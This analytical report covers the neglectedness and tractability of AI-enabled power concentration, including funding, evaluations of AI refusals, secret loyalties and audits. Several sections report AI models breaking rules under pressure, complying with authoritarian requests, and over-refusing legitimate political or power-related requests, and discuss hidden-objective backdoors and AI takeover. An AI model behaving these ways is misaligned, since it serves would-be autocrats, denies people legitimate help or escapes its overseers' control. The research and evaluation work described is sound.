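All four communities tend to support outside scrutiny of AI companies, though for different reasons. AI ethics researchers don't want the industry to evaluate itself, and safety researchers want auditors who can find secret loyalties. Early outside access to a company's best models would help competitors catch up and shorten the time in which a chief executive could use those models while no one else knows what they can do. Almost everyone would favor limits on government surveillance, though the governments concerned would not.

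Having more AI developers leaves each with less power, but Korinek and Vipra accept that rivals may cut corners on safety to get ahead. They think governments might have to accept less competition if AI became dangerous enough. Compulsory sharing of research carries a similar risk, because research that rivals can read may also help someone build a weapon.

Treating AI as a utility could weaken a useful check on government power, which is a company's ability to refuse a government's demands. A strict duty to serve every customer might have made it illegal for Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's terms, although a rule against discrimination would probably allow restrictions that apply equally to all customers. Lawmakers who want to limit the power of AI companies would have to decide whether a company may still refuse a government.

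The effect of public AI on power concentration depends on who controls it. A model developed by universities or an independent agency would give citizens and legislatures another source of advice. A single national project under the president's control could also be called public, but it would create the kind of concentration that many safety researchers fear most.

Researchers disagree about open models, both within and between these communities. Korinek and Vipra explain that distributing an existing model for free benefits consumers most, because one person's use of it takes nothing away from anyone else. But they think openness would no longer be feasible for models that posed severe safety risks. The Future of Life Institute doubts that openness would spread power very far, because today's technology giants grew even though most of their core products had open alternatives. The AI Now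 Institute reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek, since people who download a model still need somewhere to run it.

One of the institute's grants funds research on safeguards that survive when someone modifies an open model. Users can currently remove most safeguards by training the model a little more. Durable safeguards would make open models safer to release and so remove much of the conflict with competition policy.

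## How much attention the problem gets, and whether it is too little

Antitrust officials, civil liberties lawyers and democracy researchers vastly outnumber the people who study how AI could put a few people permanently in charge. Extreme power concentration looks very neglected if only the smaller group's work counts towards preventing it, and much less so if the larger group's work counts too.

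Neglectedness depends only on how much effort a problem already receives, since the problem's size is counted separately, under scale. One more person adds about 8% to a field of 12 people and less than 0.1% to a field of 1,200.

### Counting people and papers

In late 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk, and even fewer doing so full-time. In 2026, someone who works in the field guessed on LessWrong that perhaps a dozen people worked on it full-time, mainly at Forethought, Formation Research (which studies lock-in) and the writer's own organisation. The two figures are compatible because the first includes people who work on the problem part-time.

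Both figures are insiders' counts of the people they knew about, not survey results. The insiders could easily have missed a military lawyer who drafts rules for commanding drones, or an engineer who protects an AI company's models from tampering, because such people may never describe their work as preventing power concentration. Others are hard to classify. A researcher who builds audits for hidden goals makes both secret loyalties and misaligned AI easier to catch, so she could count as a full-time worker on either problem or as half a worker on each. The figures are probably a fair guide to how many people treat extreme power concentration as their main subject, but they undercount the people whose work reduces it.

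Many more people worry about AI-enabled power concentration than work on it. In the Delphi survey, nearly a quarter of the experts put the broad category that includes power centralization among their top three concerns.

Publications are even harder to count than people, because authors use different terms for the same danger, such as "coup", "lock-in" and "stable totalitarianism". A search for "power concentration" would miss some of their papers and return many about market share. The detailed literature is new and uneven. Davidson and colleagues published *AI-Enabled Coups* only in April 2025, and 80,000 Hours thinks researchers have studied power grabs and economic forces better than the ways AI could stop people from understanding what is happening and resisting it.

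### Following the money

In 2024, the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects on AI-driven power concentration, partly to find out who was working on the problem. It chose 13 projects. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on the subject, apparently this one, though it said more money was available privately.

Four of the institute's grants ranged from $80,300 to $1,661,750. The largest, described in Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025), funds a system in which news organisations and other data providers keep control of their content and earn money each time an AI company queries it. Two grants went to investigative journalism about AI developers' influence, with $350,000 listed in Future of Life Institute's *CalMatters* (2025) and $315,975 in Future of Life Institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025). The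 smallest, described in Future of Life Institute's *Formation Research* (2025), supports a model for forecasting how likely different kinds of lock-in are.

These four grants total $2.4 million. The institute had expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000. If the other nine grants fell in that range, the whole programme cost between $3.3 million and $6.9 million, so the institute may have spent more than it first offered.

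Much of this money pays for work on milder problems than permanent rule by a few people. OpenMined's project accounts for 69% of the $2.4 million and would mainly help publishers bargain with AI companies. The forecasting project is the most relevant of the four to extreme power concentration and accounts for 3%. The journalism is between these two in relevance, since reporters could expose a plot but will mostly cover lobbying and other ordinary influence. So even for a programme with "power concentration" in its title, the amount that counts as funding for the problem depends on how strictly someone defines it.

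Longview Philanthropy could greatly increase the total. Its 2026 call, which closed on July 2, covers 12 areas, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. It also offers money to individuals who want to move into the field. Longview does not appear to have announced any awards yet. One typical grant in each area would cost a total of $1.2 million to $24 million a year. That ranges from about what the Future of Life Institute's programme would spend per year if it spread $4 million over three years to about 18 times as much.

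Alignment research receives far more money than work on AI-enabled power concentration. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) describes a single British government programme that is funding teams in eight countries, with a second round planned. The first round is worth about $35 million at $1.30 to the pound. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a two-year grant of $10.9 million to OpenMined for testing frontier models, more than six times what OpenMined was due to get from the Future of Life Institute.

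Together, the British programme and the OpenMined grant come to about $46 million, more than ten times the $4 million that the Future of Life Institute offered. AI safety funding is at least that large, since this sum leaves out other funders, universities and AI companies' own safety teams. A full total would also require some arbitrary choices about what to count. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably is both alignment work and product improvement. Similarly, the OpenMined grant falls under AI safety, but if OpenMined's tools let outsiders examine frontier models, they could also make it harder for a chief executive to hide a secret loyalty in one.

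### What a broader count adds

80,000 Hours accepts that much of the work of governments, courts, universities and civil society helps prevent more moderate forms of power concentration. In the United States, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union campaigns against government surveillance, and Public Citizen tracks technology companies' lobbying. This work is hard to separate from ordinary democratic activity. Judges and election officials also stop people from taking power illegitimately, and counting all of them would make the problem look like one of the least neglected in the world.

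Some funding falls between the narrow and broad counts. According to Granted AI (2026), ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, have committed $500 million to public-interest work on AI. The first $18 million, announced in May 2026, included $500,000 each for nine organisations and $3 million for an initiative on AI and civic life. These details come from a vendor's blog and may be inaccurate. If even 1% of the $500 million went to work that made lasting rule by a small group less likely, that would be $5 million, more than the Future of Life Institute originally offered.

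Research on market power is another example. The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows* lists eight projects, selected from 201 applicants, with grants of up to $70,000 each. Their subjects include the investors behind AI start-ups and automated trading in Europe's energy market. This research could help regulators keep the industry competitive, but none of the eight projects is closely related to coups.

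| Funding | Purpose | Amount | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | AI-driven power concentration | Up to $4 million offered | Private funding, and the final total |
| Longview Philanthropy | Extreme power concentration | $100,000 to $2 million a year for a typical grant | How many grants it will make |
| European AI & Society Fund | Market power in AI | Up to $560,000 | Other competition research |
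| Ten foundations, reported by Granted AI | AI in the public interest | $500 million committed | How much of it concerns power |
| British programme, reported by Griffin | Alignment | £27 million | Later rounds and other funders |
| Good Ventures | Testing frontier models | $10.9 million over two years | Other AI safety grants |

Longview Philanthropy says most of its 12 areas already have active research communities. Those communities can still neglect important questions. For example, many people work on whether a human should approve each strike by an autonomous weapon, but Longview is more interested in who would command a whole network of such weapons and how to stop one person from misusing it. A treaty requiring human approval for every strike would do little to restrain a president who could choose the people giving that approval.

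Older fields hardly cover some parts of the problem. Civil liberties lawyers have fought surveillance for decades, but no established profession looks for secret loyalties in AI systems. A researcher who mapped possible routes to lock-in rated AI-enabled coups as highly neglected and misaligned AI as much less so. The researcher also thought social scientists had studied democratic decline extensively but AI's part in it too little.

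One way to combine the narrow and broad counts is to give each person in a neighbouring field a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how much their work helps compared with a specialist's:

Effective effort = specialists + (people in neighbouring fields × their average weight)

Suppose there are 36 specialists and 10,000 people in neighbouring fields. The 10,000 is invented, and the weights are guesses, but the example shows how much depends on them:

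| What counts | Effective number of people | Share one more specialist adds |
|---|---|---|
| Only a dozen full-time specialists | 12 | 8.3% |
| All 36 specialists | 36 | 2.8% |
| Neighbouring fields at a weight of 0.1% | 46 | 2.2% |
| Neighbouring fields at a weight of 1% | 136 | 0.7% |
| Neighbouring fields at a weight of 10% | 1,036 | 0.1% |

Raising the weight from 0.1% to 10% makes the problem look over 20 times less neglected, even though people are doing the same work as before. Safety researchers tend to choose a low weight because they expect AI to replace the officials and workers that older safeguards rely on. Someone who expects those people to keep their jobs for decades should choose a higher weight.

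Antitrust work restrains company heads much more than heads of state, so it should count for more when estimating how much attention the danger from company heads gets. The danger from heads of state could therefore be more neglected, even though far more people work to limit governments in general.

### The case that it deserves more

Davidson and colleagues describe the risk of AI-enabled coups as "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". When Filan introduced his interview with Davidson in August 2025, he said more tentatively that the risk could be comparably important.

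Neglect can make human takeover the better problem to work on even if AI takeover would be worse. Suppose the two are equally likely and equally easy to prevent, but human takeover is only a tenth as bad, as in Davidson and colleagues' example. An extra person then does more good working against human takeover if more than ten times as many people already work on misalignment. With 36 people working on power concentration, the threshold is 360 people working on misalignment. If neighbouring fields add the equivalent of another 100 specialists on power concentration, the threshold rises to 1,360.

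Alignment research very probably employs more than 360 people, since one British programme alone supports 60 teams. Whether it employs more than 1,360 is less clear, and again depends on who is counted. If an antitrust lawyer counts as a hundredth of a specialist, then the cybersecurity and software-testing engineers whose work helps keep AI systems under control should also be given some weight.

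The break-even point also depends on probability, doubling to 720 people on the narrow count and 2,720 on the broad one if a human takeover is half as likely as an AI takeover. It would shift again if one risk were easier to reduce than the other. So the case for giving power concentration more attention seems fairly strong if the two risks are similar in size, but much weaker if human takeover is both unlikely and mild, unless one gives existing institutions almost no weight.

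### Whether the field has already considered it

A commenter on Davidson's essay about human takeover called the subject a blind spot for LessWrong and found it embarrassing how little the community had thought about whether a future under human control would be good. The commenter had more than dictators in mind, and was also unsure that US government control of the world would be good.

Another participant disagreed, saying that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent extreme suffering, had often discussed the question, and that several LessWrong members had concluded that human takeover would probably be less bad than AI takeover. The participant still thought the subject deserved more attention.

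The reply shows that some people had thought about the problem, but not that the field gave it enough effort. Private conversations leave little for others to check or build on. The conclusion also covered only how bad the two outcomes would be, not how likely they are or how many people work on each.

The same commenter explained how people might have overlooked the problem. They tend to ask what it would take for the future to go extremely well, and the answer usually involves humans controlling AI. But to decide whether to work on alignment, they need to compare the average future under human control with the average future under AI control. Some futures under human control are dictatorships, which lower the average.

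A third participant refined this comparison, arguing that alignment research matters most when it turns a narrow failure into a narrow success. AI systems that developers narrowly failed to align may keep some human values. Suppose the average future under human control is worth 60, the average future under AI control is worth 10, and a narrow failure is worth 30. Research that turns that failure into a success then gains 30 points instead of 50.

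This makes alignment research look somewhat less valuable relative to other work. But the participant added that alignment research can also improve how AI systems would behave if they took over, which would restore some of its value. Futures in which developers barely succeed may also be worse than average, because their AI might follow its operators' orders but do badly on things they forgot to ask for.

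### Whether misalignment should come first

A simple argument for putting misalignment first is that people can rule through AI only if they can control it. If alignment fails, efforts to divide control among many people achieve nothing, but if it succeeds, people still have a chance to decide who controls the AI. On this view, it is sensible that few people work on power concentration while alignment is unsolved.

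The weakness of this argument is that laws and institutions take time to change. Davidson and colleagues think safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help someone stage a coup, so preparation has to begin now. Longview Philanthropy thinks some hard-to-reverse steps could plausibly happen within five years. For example, if developers solved alignment in 2031 and a legislature only then began working on rules for military AI, which took four years to write and enforce, armies could have obedient AI without those rules until 2035.

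Power concentration and misalignment also need partly different people. A constitutional lawyer who stops studying presidential control of the army will probably not become an alignment researcher, since most of her expertise would go unused there. The two fields therefore compete less for staff than their headcounts suggest. They compete more directly for money and for machine learning researchers who could work on either problem. Someone who thinks misalignment is the greater danger could reasonably encourage those researchers to switch to it and leave the lawyer where she is.

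Misalignment could also be given priority because it threatens everyone alike, while the harm from a human takeover depends on who takes over. Funders may find it easier to support a cause with no human opponent, but that does not make the risk of a human takeover any smaller.

Other people would rather stop the technology that creates both risks. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours profile complained that its list of possible measures left out their preferred stopgap, a ban on artificial superintelligence until people know how to use such systems well. If a ban would prevent both kinds of takeover, people campaigning for a ban are already working on power concentration, and the narrow count should include them.

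How much a campaign for a ban reduces the risk depends on its chance of success. If it had a 10% chance of securing a lasting ban that prevented every takeover, it would remove a tenth of the risk and leave the rest to people working on safeguards. The prospect of a ban therefore justifies spending less on safeguards only if a ban is likely, or if campaigners could achieve much more with the extra money than people working on safeguards could.

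### Why so few people work on it

The problem gets little attention partly because it seemed remote until recently. Staging a coup with AI requires systems that can do the work of soldiers, hackers or officials, and few people expected such systems soon. 80,000 Hours admits that some of the routes to power concentration it describes may sound far-fetched, and calls one of them even more "sci-fi" than the rest. A young academic might reasonably hesitate to build a career on a subject that colleagues would find hard to take seriously.

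The LessWrong writer who counted a dozen full-time workers thought most people agreed that the problem was large and that few people worked on it, but that many were unsure how to help. There are also hardly any jobs, so the field cannot absorb many newcomers and remains small.

The subject also spans several disciplines. Preventing a coup by a head of state might require a constitutional lawyer, a military officer and someone who can inspect an AI model. Each may assume that the others are handling the problem, and an academic department has little reason to hire someone whose work falls mostly outside its field.

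Some of the neglect is deliberate. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, yet advises most people to keep it in mind instead of working on it directly. It worries that careless work could give ambitious people ideas or set off a scramble for power. It also recommends less confrontational language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". If this advice is right, the field should still grow beyond a few dozen people, but doubling it quickly could do harm, and the best approach might be to add experienced people slowly.

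The subject is also politically sensitive. Longview Philanthropy will not fund partisan proposals or attempts to influence elections, and warns applicants that others could misinterpret or politicise their work. A careful study of how a president might misuse military AI can look like an attack on the sitting president. Universities and charities that depend on government money or goodwill therefore have a reason to choose another topic.

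A less charitable explanation is that AI safety researchers avoid the subject because of their ties to AI companies. Many of them work for these companies, hope to, or need access to their models. They may find it easier to warn a chief executive about misaligned AI, which threatens him too, than to write about him as a possible dictator. This could happen without anyone telling researchers what to study, if they choose topics less likely to cause conflict.

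There is some evidence against this. Davidson and colleagues think leaders within AI projects pose the greatest risk of inserting secret loyalties, and the Future of Life Institute pays journalists to investigate how AI developers gain political power. Concern about concentrated power is not taboo inside the companies either. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But a company can easily make a general promise, and Forethought and the Future of Life Institute are outside the companies, so their willingness to discuss the subject is weak evidence about people whose salaries depend on an AI developer.

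A better test would compare what researchers inside and outside the companies write about, allowing for their different skills. If employees wrote about misalignment as often as outsiders did but much less often about takeovers by company heads, ties to the companies would be a plausible cause. The test could also check whether employees changed subject after leaving.

Fear of political retaliation might explain why few people study takeovers by heads of state, especially if they need a government grant or a security clearance. Company ties would not explain it, because researchers could discuss such takeovers without accusing their employers.

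## What further work could achieve

A neglected problem is worth working on only if it is tractable, meaning that extra work would solve a reasonable share of it. The marginal value of one more person or dollar is often lower than the average value of those already committed, because the first people to work on a problem tend to take the most promising projects. 80,000 Hours thinks it is too early to tell how tractable extreme power concentration is, because so few people have tried to reduce it. It also doesn't know how much of the problem would remain if governments and companies adopted every measure on its list.

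### The thirty-first person

Suppose 30 people work on power concentration and 1,000 work on some other risk. A simple way to represent diminishing returns is:

Share of risk removed = ceiling × people ÷ (people + halfway number)

The ceiling is the largest share of the risk that any amount of work could remove. The halfway number is the number of people needed to remove half of that share. All the inputs below are invented.

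| | Power concentration | The other risk |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 1,000 |
| Ceiling | 20% | 40% |
| Halfway number | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share removed so far | 4.6% | 20% |
| Extra share the next person removes | 0.12% | 0.01% |

The thirty-first person working on one risk removes about twelve times as large a share of it as the 1,001st person working on the other. If the two risks have the same expected harm, the thirty-first person also does about twelve times as much good. Joining the larger field does more good only if its risk has more than about twelve times the expected harm.

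Plausible changes to the inputs can erase this advantage. If the ceiling for power concentration is 2%, because most of the risk comes from economic forces that nobody can stop, the thirty-first person removes about 0.012%, hardly more than the newcomer in the larger field removes. If it would also take 1,000 people to get halfway, the figure falls to about 0.002%, a fifth of what the newcomer in the larger field achieves. The formula may also be wrong to assume that the first person achieves the most. For example, a constitutional lawyer, a military officer and an expert on auditing AI might each achieve little without the other two.

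The choice of project may matter as much as the choice of field. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* describes data on health treatments in which the best were about 10 times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Nobody has comparable data on ways to prevent power concentration. If projects varied as much here, the median project would achieve only a sixth as much as the average one. So if the average project here achieved twelve times as much as an average project elsewhere, the median one would achieve only twice as much.

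### Training AI to obey the law

AI officials and soldiers that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human ones provide. Current systems are far from this. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents respect websites' bans on automated copying, and finds that they comply less than 5% of the time when nobody mentions the rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models under identical conditions and found a gap of 46 percentage points between the most and least compliant. Financial incentives and pressure from managers caused large failures in all twelve, and writing the rule into a model's standing instructions was not enough to prevent them.

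Telling a model to obey the law helps. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that explicit instructions to respect copyright greatly reduced violations. People given no such instruction chose copyrighted works about as often as the proprietary models did, so some of the models' failures may reflect ordinary human habits. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) found that giving agents the text of the relevant regulation helps but does not guarantee lawful behaviour, and that larger models are not more law-abiding.

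These results suggest that developers could make AI much more law-abiding than it is by default. They are less encouraging about coups, because the person instructing the AI would want to break the law. In the copyright test, open-weight models violated the law far more often when users told them to disregard it. Proprietary models resisted such instructions better, but violating copyright is much less serious than violating a constitution.

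Even an AI that always tried to obey the law would need to know what the law requires. Longview Philanthropy asks whether such an AI should refuse a seemingly valid order that it expects a court to strike down, and what it should do with a lawful order that would concentrate power. Obeying the law could also help a ruler who had seized the power to write it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority.

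### Tests of whether models refuse

Developers can also train models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, regardless of the law. The most direct test is *The Dictatorship Eval*, in which Hall gave five models 138 authoritarian requests in March 2026, such as designing a surveillance system to suppress protest. He varied how openly each request stated its purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

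All five models almost always complied when asked to make a routine change to software with an obviously authoritarian purpose. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database. This is a serious weakness, because a government automating repression would mostly need small technical jobs like that one. Hall used AI models to grade the answers and had not yet checked their grades against human ones.

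In a larger test, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those to weaken somebody else, and 23.6% of those to take power from somebody. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society.

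The results show that models respond to how many people would lose power. They do not measure willingness to assist a coup, because none of these requests involved illegal or harmful means and helping was often reasonable. Much of the difference between models seems to come from general caution, since models that refused more power-related requests also refused more of the control requests, which shifted no power.

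A high refusal rate can itself help a ruler. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models identical political requests set in different countries. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people, even for peaceful pro-government rallies. The study cannot show that Chinese regulation caused this, but it suggests that making a model refuse requests from a dictator's opponents could be as easy for a developer as making it refuse those from a would-be dictator.

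Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses his test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than earlier versions. Within months, one outsider's project changed how a leading company trains its AI, which is unusually good evidence that work in this field can have an effect. The scores will mean less now because a model can learn the test, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers have not seen. He also thinks that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's refusals.

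### What the companies promise

Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It counts a group of people, including Anthropic employees, illegitimately seizing world power among the most catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic wants Claude to apply such principles with nuanced ethical judgement.

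OpenAI relies less on the model's own judgement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society would make the company an arbiter of morality. It prefers public commitments, which it calls red-line principles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bases them on human safety and human rights. One of them, never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to make its answers deliberately less objective, restrains the company as well as its customers.

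Companies can easily write such rules, but making them cover the most important cases is harder. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that Anthropic exempts some specialised models from its constitution, and argues that these include the models it supplies to the US military. If so, the rule against illegitimate power does not apply where a head of state would be most likely to test it. Longview would like companies to publish the principles for models they build for governments, armed forces and their own use, and to say in advance what they would refuse to supply.

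Hall sets out a case against relying on refusals at all. A request to "streamline content moderation" might come from a fair public agency or from a censor, and the model often can't tell which. If private companies decide which requests from an elected government their models will accept, they take over part of the job of courts and legislatures. Hall proposes that models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build, while democratic institutions decide what the models do about it. That seems right for ordinary administration, but it offers little protection if the president has already weakened those institutions.

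### Audits, openness and oversight

Audits for secret loyalties look technically feasible. Researchers have trained AI systems with hidden objectives, and 80,000 Hours says these have so far been basic and easy to detect. Auditors can test a model in many situations, study its internal workings and search its training data. They might still fail if the developer limited their access or had much better AI than theirs. Longview suggests supporting audits with tamper-proof training logs and an independent register of each approved model's digital fingerprint, which would change if anybody altered the model. It warns that a government could use the same tools to control what companies train.

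Protecting AI models from theft and tampering is a familiar engineering problem. This protection concentrates power slightly by slowing the spread of AI to competitors, but 80,000 Hours expects the benefit of keeping insiders from corrupting a model to outweigh that effect.

Transparency and whistleblower protection have plenty of legal precedent outside AI, but there seems to be no direct evidence of how well they would prevent a seizure of power. Whistleblowers can help only while a company or ministry employs enough people for one of them to notice a plot. Longview therefore wants researchers to design ways for AI systems in government to report illegal requests. If a president could switch that reporting off, the system would need to send its reports somewhere outside the president's control.

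Oversight of government and military AI matters most for constraining heads of state, and it is probably the hardest measure to secure. A legislature could require agencies to keep records of what their AI systems did, which might make automated officials easier to inspect than human ones. But the executive would have to comply, and much of the work would be secret. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a lethal weapon system with no human in the loop by 2030, so there may still be time to write the rules first. Longview focuses on democracies because it considers autocratic governments much harder to influence, but this leaves out the countries where one person's rule is most likely to become entrenched.

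Wider access already partly exists, since open models trail the best closed ones by only months. Giving legislators and auditors early access to the newest models is technically simple but needs the developer's consent or a law. 80,000 Hours and Longview also favour building data centres in more democracies, which would spread control of computing but cost far more than the other measures.

On current evidence, audits and security seem the best areas for a technical newcomer to work on, because people can test before a crisis whether they work. These measures mainly restrain company insiders, so someone more worried about presidents has a good reason to work on government oversight, even though the evidence that it can succeed is weaker.

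### Why the work might be futile or harmful

The forces behind power concentration may be too strong to stop. If rapid self-improvement gave one developer exclusive access to vastly superior AI, 80,000 Hours accepts that this developer would arguably decide what happened next. People in authority could also remove safeguards that became inconvenient. 80,000 Hours replies that nobody yet knows how strong these forces are, and that most people with power would lose if a rival took everything, so they have a reason to cooperate.

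Hadshar is less confident that this shared interest will be enough. In an interview with Qureshi, she says that powerful people already act strategically and that she isn't betting on everyone suddenly becoming sensible. She has more hope in the many people who each hold a little power today, because AI tools could help them coordinate much faster.

The possibility that nothing can help lowers the value of further work but doesn't eliminate it. In the worked example, a 50% chance of this would halve the thirty-first person's contribution to about 0.06%, which is still around six times the contribution of the newcomer in the larger field.

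80,000 Hours recommends favoring work that is difficult to misuse, such as audits, over detailed plans of how somebody could seize power, because such plans could give ambitious people ideas. But defenders need some idea of what they are defending against, and the obvious routes, such as an army that obeys only the president, are simple enough for a would-be dictator to think of unaided. Sharing the technical details of less obvious routes only among trusted researchers would offer more protection than avoiding the subject.

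A warning is less likely to start a scramble for power if it comes with a credible safeguard, because a leader who can verify that his rivals are unable to take over has less reason to act first. But safeguards can also be misused. Hadshar notes that a tool to help citizens coordinate could also help people plan a coup.

Partisanship could also undo successful work. If one party saw limits on military AI as an attack on its president, it might repeal them at the first opportunity. Longview's refusal to fund partisan proposals reduces this danger but can't remove it. Drafting rules to take effect after the next election might help, since neither party would know whom the rules would bind.

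### Where to put people and money

80,000 Hours' advice to keep the risk in mind matters most for people who work in an AI company or on AI policy, where a decision could concentrate power by accident. 80,000 Hours thinks working on the problem directly is probably the best option for the few people who are well placed to do it. It would like more of them to work on law-following AI, audits, tools that help people reason and policies that distribute power over AI.

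Hadshar herself leans towards measures that help society understand what is happening and strengthen its checks and balances, because these would help against coups, economic pressure and manipulation alike. She is especially interested in how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in ten or twenty years. When Qureshi suggested that people would distrust what an AI told them about the powerful, Hadshar replied that events may move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. She worries most about systems that are biased enough to mislead people but not so biased that everyone stops using them.

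This preference makes sense for someone who doubts that a coup is the main danger. But public understanding is a broad goal, and there is little evidence yet that any particular tool improves it. Public understanding would also help less against a fast, secret seizure of power, which could be over before the public understood what was happening.

Longview wants the field to grow quickly. In its 2026 call, it asked for projects that produce useful results within months and offered individuals funding, typically for about three months, to move into the area. It hoped to attract former military officers, civil servants, law professors and investigative journalists, among others. It wanted grant projects to focus tightly on extreme power concentration, which would exclude much general work on public understanding, although AI tools for citizens were one of its priority areas.

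The worked example gives some support to growing early. Going from 30 people to 60 would remove another 2.9% of the risk, while the next 30 would remove only 2.0%. But fast growth could bring in careless people. If one newcomer in ten did harm and the others each removed 0.12% of the risk, recruiting the ten would be a mistake only if the harmful one added more than about nine times as much risk as each of the others removed. A provocative report on how to seize a government could conceivably do that much damage, but a failed auditing tool almost certainly couldn't. Rapid growth therefore looks safer in auditing, security and law than in studies of how a coup might work, where 80,000 Hours' caution seems more justified.
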